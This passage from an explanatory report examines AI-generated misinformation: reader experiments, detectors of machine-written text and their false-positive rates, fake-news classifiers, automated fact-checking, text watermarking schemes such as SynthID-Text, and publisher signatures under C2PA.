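According to the paper's abstract, extreme sentiment lowered trust and disclosure modestly raised it, but the detailed results support neither claim. Before disclosure, readers trusted all five versions about equally. After disclosure, average trust in the altered versions fell by about a quarter of a point, and it rose only for the neutral, balanced version. The fall was significant in one test (*p* = 0.042), but a broader analysis found no reliable effect of disclosure, and seeing the original article may have contributed to the fall.

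The paper is also inconsistent about whether tone or framing matters more, emphasizing framing in its introduction and tone in its discussion. In the results, an extreme tone clearly made readers feel worse, especially more disgusted, but neither tone nor framing reliably affected trust before disclosure.

Participants also failed to notice that the models had removed or played down opposing views. They rated the imbalance of the one-sided versions at 5.38 and 5.42 out of 7, almost the same as the original's 5.33. Omission is effective because readers cannot easily tell that a viewpoint is missing if they never saw it.

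The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects on trust. Given how much the ratings varied, a comparison between two groups of 45 would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 points. Inattentive participants may also have added noise to the results. The researchers discarded written answers from 115 of the 225 participants because they were copied, irrelevant, evidently machine-written or otherwise useless, but kept those participants' ratings. Everyone read a version of the same article, which the researchers had chosen partly because it was not very polarising.

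### Headlines that attract readers and lose their trust

Readers are much more critical of sensational headlines when they can compare them with plain ones. Gherheș, Fărcașiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human-Authored Headlines*, collected 100 Romanian articles with clickbait headlines and had ChatGPT-3.5 write two more headlines for each, one clickbait and one informative. They asked 624 students in Timișoara to compare ten sets of three headlines without telling them who had written each headline. The students answered each question by choosing one headline from the set.

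| Question | Human clickbait | ChatGPT clickbait | ChatGPT informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which makes you curious? | 29.2% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Which article would you read? | 29.4% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| Which is misleading? | 32.0% | 44.7% | 23.3% |
| Which is the most honest? | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% |

Gherheș and colleagues conclude that readers consider clickbait misleading whoever writes it, but their evidence on the human headlines does not fully support this. Students called those headlines misleading 32.0% of the time, slightly less than the one-third expected from random choices. The students could pick only one headline, so ChatGPT's imitations may have drawn some of the criticism away from the human ones. They had not read the articles, so they were judging which headline looked misleading. The comparison included no informative headlines by journalists, so the study cannot show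 whether readers prefer a model's plain style to a human's.

ChatGPT's clickbait aroused the most curiosity but was the least honest. Over half of the students (54.5%) said they would stop trusting a publication that often used clickbait, and about 60% said they would probably avoid it. Yet a quarter said they chose clickbait over informative headlines often or very often, and only 12.7% said they never did. As the Upworthy tests suggest, people's stated reading preferences are a poor guide to what they click on.

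A headline can therefore win an A/B test and still harm the publisher. Suppose a newspaper shows a headline to 1,000 regular readers, and a sensational version gets 30 clicks instead of 20. If each reader would have opened another 100 articles over the next year, driving away one of them loses the newspaper 100 clicks, ten times the gain. The test records the extra clicks within hours but misses the later loss. A content farm that reaches strangers through a recommendation feed has few regular readers to lose, so the test result is nearly right for such a site.

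Readers who distrust a kind of source can apparently still be influenced by its claims. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. Explaining beforehand why AI can be unreliable made participants trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its claims afterwards did. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for labels.

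### The argument that demand is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that producing more machine-written misinformation may change very little, even if it persuades the people who read it. Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The argument rests on several premises, and the evidence since 2023 supports some better than others.

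**Misleading content is already plentiful.** It costs little to make, it is seldom behind a paywall, and most of it goes unnoticed. More of it would matter only if people were looking for false stories and could not find enough. The rewritten news on sites that the Russian-linked network CopyCop set up in 2024 attracted little or no sharing, which supports this premise.

**Demand limits how much misleading material people consume.** Simon, Altay and Mercier cite research showing that a small, very active group accounts for most of this consumption. Its members tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions, and they seek the material out. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an update after the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) call the role of demand perhaps the most important lesson of the research.

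The French content farms are a serious problem for this premise. People who opened an article about the abolition of banknotes were interested in their money, and Google's feed showed them a story about it. They were not necessarily partisans looking for false stories. True and false stories can both satisfy an interest in money, so what people read depends partly on which stories exist and which ones the feed promotes. Around a third of the French population visited these sites in one month, far more than a committed fringe. But nobody knows how many of the articles they read were false, or how many readers believed them.

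Language models do not give people more time to read, so a new article has to compete with everything else, including entertainment. Cheaply produced text can still take a larger share of that limited time. Brown Brothers Media's articles, for example, crowded out other outlets in Google News.

**Better wording adds little.** Propagandists could already have polished their material more, but they often use a genuine photograph out of context because that works well enough. Simon and Altay add that the source matters more than the quality, so a blurred video that the BBC vouches for is far more influential than a sharp one from an unknown account. The experiments with fixed texts broadly support this premise, since the models mostly matched human writers but did not surpass them.

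Language models can also improve reliable journalism. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to increase 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before the overall balance got worse. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let *s* be the share of misinformation in what people read. If reading of misinformation grows by a fraction *g*ₘ and reading of reliable news by *g*ᵣ, the increase in misinformation is the larger of the two only if

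*g*ₘ / *g*ᵣ > (1 − *s*) / *s*.

The right-hand side is 19 when *s* is 5% and 99 when *s* is 1%.

This calculation assumes that accurate and misleading articles cancel each other out, but an accurate football report does not help someone who has read the wrong date for an election. The result also depends on what counts as misinformation. If researchers count only false stories, or only sites known for publishing them, they leave out articles like the misleading one about the swimming pool, in which every sentence is true. Including such articles would raise *s* and make the balance easier to tip.

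Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

### Targeting and repetition

The evidence so far favours the sceptics over those who point out that a model can write a separate version for every reader. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its untailored messages. Other research found diminishing returns from tailoring a message to more than a few characteristics. The operator also needs accurate data about each person and a way to reach them, and a language model provides neither.

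Much cruder targeting may be enough to win clicks. Hostility towards outsiders won clicks in the Upworthy tests, and to exploit that, a publisher only has to know which side its audience is on. The YouTube channels about collapsing Democratic states need no personal data. But higher engagement is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

Goldstein and colleagues measured the effect of a single article, but they point out that a propagandist could publish the same claim many times in different words. In reply, Simon and Altay point to a field experiment that showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. In laboratory studies, people tend to believe claims they have heard before, but the effect disappears when they distrust the source. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans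 and reduced it among Democrats.

The voters in the field experiment could presumably recognise an advertisement, and they already knew who Donald Trump was. CopyCop's operators hide the source and spread a story across sites that seem unrelated, so readers have less reason to discount the repetition. The experiment is therefore good evidence about election advertising but weaker evidence about disguised news.

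### Local news gaps and search results

Readers' limited attention restricts the reach of misleading text less where little else competes for it. In a town without a newspaper, a fake local news site may be the only one that covers the council. Simon and Altay concede that machine-written content could have a stronger effect in such places and in data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. They doubt that it would do better there than authentic material or human-written falsehoods.

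The evidence on local news is thin. Propaganda about obscure subjects had a large effect, which suggests that people are easier to persuade when they know little else, as would be the case with many local matters. But Williams and colleagues found that models were less convincing with some local material, such as a changed election date in London, though their models date from 2024 or earlier. A small newsroom with no time to check can also pass a false story on to readers who trust it, as some Armenian outlets reportedly did before the 2026 election. None of the experiments described here compares readers who have a local newspaper with readers who do not, so the size of the effect of lacking one is unknown.

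The number of pages can directly affect search results. Suppose a results page has ten places. A hundred cheaply produced articles may never appear if a thousand good ones answer the question, but they can fill eight of the places if only two good ones exist, even if nobody wanted a false answer. Operators who build sites to influence search engines presumably count on this, and Google's spam updates have not stopped such sites from multiplying.

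Chatbots that search the web could extend the problem, because a reader sees one answer and may never look at the pages it draws on. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. The survey was done before researchers described the fake American local news sites that seem to have been built for chatbots. Measuring the sites' influence would require comparing chatbots' answers about the same candidates with and without those sites among the sources.

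## Tests of detectors for machine-written and misleading text

Search companies and advertisers that want to avoid misleading machine-written articles need software to find them, because they cannot read every page. Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is misleading.

| | Accurate | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A local report that the swimming pool is closing for a new filter | The propaganda article claiming that Saudi Arabia would help pay for the American border wall |
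| Written by a model | The technology stories on the automated site that 404 Media paid for | The articles claiming that France would abolish banknotes |

A perfect detector of machine writing would flag 404 Media's accurate stories and clear the article about the border wall. It would also have cleared most of what DC Weekly published before September 2023, because its operators were then copying human-written articles. An advertiser may have reasons to avoid machine-written pages whether or not the pages are true, such as not wanting to pay for copies of other publishers' work.

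### How detectors recognise machine writing

Most detectors calculate a score for a text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts flagged, and the detection rate, which is the share of machine-written texts flagged.

One family of detectors measures how predictable the words are. A language model mostly draws likely tokens, so a second language model can usually predict its text more easily than a person's. The simplest score for a text of *n* tokens is the average log-probability

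*s* = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the second model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A higher score means more predictable text. Formulaic prose is predictable whoever writes it, so a method called Binoculars uses two models. It divides how surprising one model finds the text by how surprising it finds the other model's predictions for the same passage. These methods need no examples of machine writing.

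Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine texts. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within it. To reduce false positives, Pangram's developers repeatedly look for human texts that resemble machine writing and train the classifier on them.

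A trained classifier can also learn accidental patterns in its training data. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained classifiers on Kazakh texts in which the machine-written passages were somewhat shorter than the human ones. One classifier wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as machine-written, and 24.4% when Ozaman cut the passages to their first 50 words. The increase seems to be partly because the classifier had learned to treat brevity as a sign of machine writing.

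### Full-length English text

The best commercial detectors work very well on ordinary English articles. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and on matching texts by each of four language models. The texts included 300 news articles averaging about 460 words.

| Detector | Human news articles wrongly flagged | Machine-written news articles missed, by model |
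|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 77.8% | 5.7–14.3% |

The free detector did badly because its developers had trained it on text by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The figures for all four make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on.

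Newer language models have not made plain machine text harder to detect. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote some passages in response to a basic request and others in the style of a particular author.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine passages missed | Imitations missed |
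|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Most of the missed imitations were of scientific writing. The detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific imitations, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction and 4% to 19% in blog posts. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of those by each of the other two language models. Epoch AI did not test news articles.

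Even with no false positives among 495 passages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% if the passages were independent, which would mean 600 wrong flags in 100,000 human articles. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's latest commercial version on a much larger sample, 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. This agrees with the rate of about 1 in 10,000 that Pangram gives in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Pangram gave the researchers free use of its software but did not direct their work.

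The free detectors in the same study made many more mistakes. Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector would flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. Of 1.34 million English web pages from before 2022, Binoculars flagged 3.0% and a free version of Pangram flagged 4.5%. The free Pangram's false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that menus and page templates triggered them. A detector's false positive rate on web pages can therefore be several times its rate on clean prose.

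### Short texts

A threshold that works for an article can fail for a headline. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why with a short derivation. A predictability score is an average over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. If the spread shrinks with the square root of length, and a threshold lies *z* standard deviations above the human average at length *n*₀, the false positive rate at length *n* is

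1 − Φ( *z* √(*n*/*n*₀) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A false positive rate of 1% requires *z* = 2.33. For texts a quarter as long, the square root is one half, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and the rate rises to 12.2%.

In tests on Wikipedia, news and product reviews, Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human passages as machine-written, using a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token ones. A detector based on average log-probability, with its threshold set the same way, flagged only 1% of the 10-token passages, because human text scored as less predictable in short passages, presumably because the scoring model had little context to predict from.

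Setting a separate threshold for each length kept false positives at about 5%, but it could not make up for the information that short passages lack. With these thresholds, Binoculars detected 59% of machine-written passages at 200 tokens, 29% at 100 and 13% at 20. An Upworthy headline of 15 words has roughly 20 tokens, so at that rate the detector would identify about one machine-written headline in eight and wrongly flag about one human-written headline in 20. Janga and Zhan propose that detectors report "insufficient evidence" for texts this short.

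They used small, fairly old models both to write and to score the passages, and trained classifiers seem to do better. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram's accuracy largely held up below 50 words, while the other detectors became unreliable. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents new detectors for scientific writing that caught about 88% of prose passages under 100 words in their developers' own test.

### Other languages and edited texts

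Detectors trained on English can be useless in another language. Ozaman tested five popular free ones on 1,530 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. One wrongly flagged 81.4% of them as machine-written and another flagged 59.3%, while a third flagged nothing, whether human or machine-written. With thresholds reset to flag about 1% of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of machine text.

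The gap also affects better-supported languages. Visokay and colleagues found that, on a test collection in eight languages other than English, the free version of Pangram caught 36% of machine-written texts and the commercial version caught 71%. The collection did not include French, but the results help explain why Manach avoids automatic detectors when he looks for machine-generated French news sites.

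People writing in a second language are at particular risk of having their work flagged as machine-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026), which examines academic writing by non-native speakers, reports that several predictability-based detectors flagged more than 99% of human texts. A detector that flags nearly everything will catch nearly all machine text, so a high detection rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate.

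Text that a person wrote and a model edited has no single correct label. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% of scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that had been lightly edited with AI, and GPTZero flagged 38%. These flags are correct if the detector is meant to find any use of a model, but they are false accusations if it is meant to find text that a model wrote. A newspaper whose reporters use a model to correct their grammar could face the same problem.

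Detectors that measure how predictable a text is mostly miss AI editing. *SnapJudge* reports a test in which Binoculars, one such detector, caught 0.9% of AI-edited passages and a trained classifier caught 59.3%. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars detected 34% of texts that people and models had written together, while the free version of Pangram detected 94%. Two detectors can disagree about a text because they measure different things.

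Rewriting machine text to disguise its origin also weakens detection, but studies differ on how much. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that fewer than 4% of machine-written abstracts remained detectable afterwards. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still missed few texts disguised with one commercial tool, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were more vulnerable. The two studies used different texts, and detectors and disguising tools change often. Detectors are likely to work better against careless operators, since a content farm that publishes articles without reading them may not bother to disguise them.

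### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags if machine-written articles are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text, and a company runs it on 100,000 articles.

| | A tenth are machine-written | A hundredth are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles | 10,000 | 1,000 |
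| Machine-written articles flagged | 9,500 | 950 |
| Human articles flagged | 900 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second there are so many human articles that the wrong flags outnumber the right ones. In general, if a share *b* of articles is machine-written, the detection rate is *t* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of flags that are right is

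*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The actual share of text involving AI varies widely by source. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and they cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles in summer 2025. At those shares, 97% of the flags from the detector above would be correct for web pages and 90% for newspapers. But the free version of Pangram caught only 72% of machine text in a standard test and flagged 4.5% of old web pages. If those rates held for newspapers, only 61% of its flags would be correct.

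The false positive rate matters most when machine text is rare. If the detector in the table wrongly flagged only 1 human article in 10,000, 99% of its flags would be right even if only 1% of the articles were machine-written. But Ozaman calculates that if 5% of Kazakh submissions were machine-written, 93% of one free detector's flags and 97% of another's would be wrong.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reporter who publishes 200 articles a year would receive about two wrong flags a year, so an editor who treated one flag as proof would eventually accuse most of the newsroom. Judging a site is safer when many of its articles are tested. A site with 100 human-written articles should receive about one flag, and 40 would be hard to explain by chance. Even then, the site's template might be triggering the detector, as seems to have happened on some of the old web pages.

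Researchers who only want to know how much machine text exists can correct for these errors. If a detector flags a share *q* of all articles, the estimated share of machine-written ones is

(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the right-hand column of the table, the detector flags 1.94% of the articles, and the formula corrects this to the true figure of 1%. Visokay and colleagues used a version that lets error rates differ by language, length and type of website. This kind of correction gives a reliable total but doesn't show which flagged articles are machine-written.

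*Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes a survey in which experts doubted purely technical detection and preferred standards for recording where content comes from, along with regulation. The tests support that doubt for free detectors, short texts and less common languages, but much less for commercial detectors used on full-length English articles.

### A classifier trained on human headlines

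Detecting misleading text is harder, because true and misleading texts don't differ consistently in their wording. Developers often train classifiers on examples anyway. McCutcheon's master's thesis at Lakehead University in Canada, *Large-Scale News Headline Quality Analysis*, used 57.5 million headlines and links from news sites. Half came from sites that experts had rated above a quality cut-off, and half from sites rated below it.

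McCutcheon tested two main classifiers. DistilBERT, a small language model, used the words themselves and matched the site's rating for 90% of the headlines. A "bagging" classifier, in which 25 decision trees vote, used 115 measurements, such as counts of parts of speech, and matched the rating for 88%.

He then asked 14 small open-weight models for 28,000 fake headlines, half of them realistic and professional ("high quality") and half over-the-top ("low quality"). The models refused 19 requests, or 0.07%. DistilBERT's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell to 54–63%, depending on which model wrote the headlines, and the bagging classifier's fell to 35–48%. Guessing would give 50%. These ranges exclude two Gemma models, which kept repeating the same headlines.

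Accuracy here means agreement with the style that McCutcheon had requested, not success in recognising fake news, because every headline was fake. Both classifiers rated most of the headlines as low quality, whatever the requested style. Across all 14 models, DistilBERT did so for 74% and the bagging classifier for 81%. The test does not show whether a low rating would be a useful warning about fakes, because McCutcheon did not include accurate machine-written headlines, and the classifiers might have rated those as low quality too.

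The bagging classifier scored below chance because it rated about 25% of the over-the-top headlines as high quality, but only 14% of the realistic ones. The thesis's summary table reverses these figures, which would imply an accuracy of 55% and contradicts its results for the individual models. Whatever the classifier had learned from human headlines, such as typical sentence structure at respected sites, did not carry over to headlines written by a model.

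### When style decides the verdict

Classifiers for whole articles have a similar weakness. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* tests them on political articles that fact-checkers had labelled real or fake. The researchers used a language model to make the real articles more negative and the fake ones more positive. The F1 score, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, fell from 81 to 60 for a standard trained classifier and from 90 to 78 for one trained to resist changes of style.

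An untrained Llama model's score fell by only 5 points, but it started at just 73. The model tended to judge neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. Of the 22 fake articles it recognised in their original wording, it accepted 10 as real after a neutral rewrite. Such a detector is therefore more likely to pass a false story if it is written calmly, and may reject an accurate but sensational one.

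The test used only 90 political articles, and the rewriting did not always preserve the facts. An expert checked ten rewrites of each kind and found changed facts in three of the negative ones, mostly altered quotations, and in none of the neutral ones. Some of the "real" articles that the classifiers rejected may therefore have contained something false. The neutral rewrites avoid this problem, so they provide better evidence.

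A Llama model that the researchers trained on neutral rewrites scored 88 on neutral political articles, compared with 59 for the untrained one. The training makes the classifier less dependent on tone, but it still classifies an article without looking anything up.

Some fake-news detectors may partly be detecting machine writing. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors flagged fake news more readily when a machine had written it, and also flagged real news that a model had paraphrased. It also cites a study in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found that detectors had more trouble with fake news after a model had paraphrased it. Paraphrasing can therefore lead a detector to flag real news or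 miss fake news, depending on the detector.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

If an article is a rewrite, software can compare it with the original to find altered numbers or missing facts, instead of judging the rewrite's style. In the library example, no analysis of the misleading version alone could show that the original also included a promise of longer opening hours on Thursdays.

A simple approach measures how similar a rewrite is in meaning to the original, but an unfaithful rewrite can still score high. Das and Dodge found paraphrases that scored as very similar to the original even though their sentiment had shifted. Changing a number probably also has little effect on the score, since "80 deaths" and "78 deaths" differ by a single token.

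A language model can instead read both texts and look for factual differences. The sentiment study asked Llama 3.1 8B to do this for the 30 rewrites that the expert had checked. Agreement between the model and the expert had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high enough for sorting articles but too low to replace the expert. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models may do better.

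Comparing two 1,000-word articles is cheap. They have about 2,800 tokens in total, which cost 0.06 cents to read with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol. Finding the original is difficult for an outsider, but a publisher already has it, and Baidu's headline system used a check of this kind during training. An invented story has no original to compare. Every honest summary also leaves things out, so somebody still has to decide which omissions matter.

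### Checking the claims

Automated fact-checkers can assess an article without an original to compare it with. They pick out its claims, search for evidence and use a language model to decide whether the evidence supports each claim. More elaborate systems browse the web and choose their own next steps.

This costs far more than comparing two texts. At the 17.86 cents per article that Huang and colleagues estimated, checking a site that publishes 6,000 articles a day would cost about $1,070 a day. Small error rates also add up within an article. For example, if a checker wrongly rejected 2% of true claims and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one claim as false in 33% of fully accurate articles with 20 claims each.

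A checker's verdict also depends on what its search finds. Wei and colleagues describe how planted documents can lead a checker to the wrong verdict, and how a mistake at one step can carry over to the next. The danger is greatest in data voids, where a search finds few pages other than the planted ones.

Text that misleads without a false statement is even harder to detect. Both claims in the misleading story about the swimming pool are true, so a checker that tests each claim separately would approve the article. To find the problem, it would have to search for the reason the pool is closing, which the article never mentions.

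## Watermarks, signed sources and labels

Detectors guess where a text came from based on its style, but the companies and people who produce the text can supply better evidence. A company that runs a model can put a watermark in the wording, a publisher can sign its articles, and anyone who publishes machine-written text can label it. European law now requires some of these measures.

### How a watermark works

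*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) presents the simplest design, which adds three steps each time the model draws a token.

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding token to get a starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the model's whole vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The division changes with the preceding token, so no word is favoured throughout the text.
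3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every favoured token, which multiplies its odds against any other token by e^δ. The model then draws the next token as usual.

If δ is 2, the odds of a favoured word over an unfavoured one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "closed" and "shut" would otherwise be equally likely and only "shut" is favoured, the model writes "shut" 88% of the time. But if one word has a probability of 99.9% and only its sole alternative is favoured, the alternative's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore affects choices between near-synonyms much more than names, dates and figures.

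Anyone with the key can repeat the first two steps on a finished text and count the favoured tokens. They don't need the prompt. If the text has *T* tokens, *g* of them favoured, and *c* is the share expected by chance, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *cT*) / √(*Tc*(1 − *c*)).

The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the favoured-token count in unmarked text. With *c* = 0.5, a passage with 130 favoured tokens out of 200 has a surplus of 30 and a *z* of 4.2. A headline with 10 out of 15 has almost the same proportion, but its *z* is only 1.3.

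A threshold of 4 should flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the true rate can be higher because the formula is an approximation. Formulaic prose or a second-language writer's style, which can mislead ordinary detectors, does not make favoured tokens more common, because the key assigns them at random.

Better software cannot solve the problem of short texts. With *c* = 0.5, the highest possible *z* is √*T*, reached only when every token is favoured. A 15-token headline therefore cannot score above 3.9, which is below the threshold, and a 20-token headline would need 19 favoured tokens to reach it. A text in which 65% of tokens are favoured needs about 180 tokens to reach the threshold. If only 55% are favoured, as might happen in a report full of names and figures, it needs 1,600.

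### Google's tournament

Google's system, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of adding to tokens' scores. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. For a tournament of *L* rounds, the model first draws 2^*L* candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the preceding tokens give every token a random number between 0 and 1 in each round. The software pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher number in each pair wins.

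Suppose the model has written "The pool will be" and draws four candidates for the next word: "closed", "shut", "closed" and "shuttered". In the first round, the numbers are 0.31 for "closed", 0.78 for "shut" and 0.12 for "shuttered". "Shut" beats the first "closed", and the second "closed" beats "shuttered". In the final, the new numbers are 0.64 for "closed" and 0.40 for "shut", so the model writes "closed".

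To check a text, the detector recalculates the numbers for its words. In unmarked text, these numbers average 0.5. In marked text, a word's first-round number averages 2/3 if the word beat a different one, and 0.5 if it was paired with a copy of itself. If the two candidates differ with probability *d*, the average is 1/2 + *d*/6. As with the simpler design, the evidence comes from places where the model had a real choice between words.

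The system has two modes, according to Nature Asia. One slightly reduces text quality to make the watermark stronger, and the other preserves quality. Google tested the second mode on real users. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes a comparison of about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, which users could rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Watermarking* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference in the ratings.

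The trial is good evidence that users do not mind the watermark, and a company is unlikely to adopt one that makes its product worse. The trial did not test whether the watermark stays detectable once people start using the text. *Watermarking* adds that editing and paraphrasing weaken detection, and that SynthID-Text's detector can leave a text unclassified, an option Janga and Zhan recommended for short texts.

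Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of tokens changed. SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding tokens, so the detector can recover a token's numbers only if that token and the four before it are intact. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.75⁵, or 24%. In the counting design, a window of that length would reduce the 200-token passage's *z* from 4.2 to about 1.

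### Where companies use text watermarks

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed Google as marking text and OpenAI as not marking it, and found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed a method but worried about tampering and about stigmatising people who are not native English speakers. They may have more reason to ask a model for help, although a watermark does not mistake their own writing for a machine's. A year later, all three companies watermark text for at least some users.

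| Company | Method | Where it applies | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers (as of November 2025) |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through the programming interface | Eligible bodies such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses |
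| OpenAI | Its own method, textGrain | ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU; customers of the programming interface can opt in | Researchers first |

Anthropic began by marking text from models launched on or after 2 August 2026. The list in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also includes older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3, though six of these may not carry the mark reliably under non-default settings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region.

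OpenAI announced its text watermarking plans in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October 2026. The company considers textGrain at least as good as SynthID-Text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) describes an opt-in for the programming interface. A content farm's software would normally use that interface, but the farm's owner has no reason to opt in.

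In OpenAI's tests, its watermark detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages with a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). As with other detectors, most flags would be wrong if only one passage in 100 carried the watermark.

The public cannot use most of these detectors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a text watermark in 2022 and worked on one at OpenAI. He was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Companies have reason to be cautious, because someone with unlimited access to a detector could edit a text and check it repeatedly until the mark disappeared.

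An outsider without the key can barely establish that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) repeatedly asked Claude to choose one of four words after different strings of digits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits. A published test of this kind found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations, although Anthropic states that the model, Claude Fable 5.1, carries one.

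A redesigned test did find such a dependence in Fable, and not in two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, which broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance. He therefore reported the result as inconclusive. Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them developed a shift of the same size without refusing any requests. This suggests that the watermark caused the shift, but an unmarked model from another company also produced a shift that large. An outside auditor would need Anthropic's key or detector to settle whether the watermark was the cause.

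Each company's watermark key can detect only that company's text. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that all run the same open-weight model, each with its own key. A reader would have to check a text with 100 detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag a human-written text 63% of the time. To keep false positives rare, a service that combined the detectors would need a far stricter threshold for each key, and would therefore need longer texts to detect a watermark.

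### What a publisher's signature can prove

Publishers can also prove which articles are theirs. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose signed records are also called Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it too. For an article, the standard works in roughly four steps.

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the file.
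2. It puts the hash in a record with other information, such as the publisher's name, the date and any AI tools that the staff used.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only the publisher holds. A certificate connects the matching public key to the publisher's identity.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check the signature.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this exact file. If someone changed 78 deaths to 80 in a signed report, the file's hash would no longer match the signed one. Software would detect the change without needing the real death toll, which a fact-checker would have to look up. A signature also works on texts that are too short for a watermark, such as a single headline.

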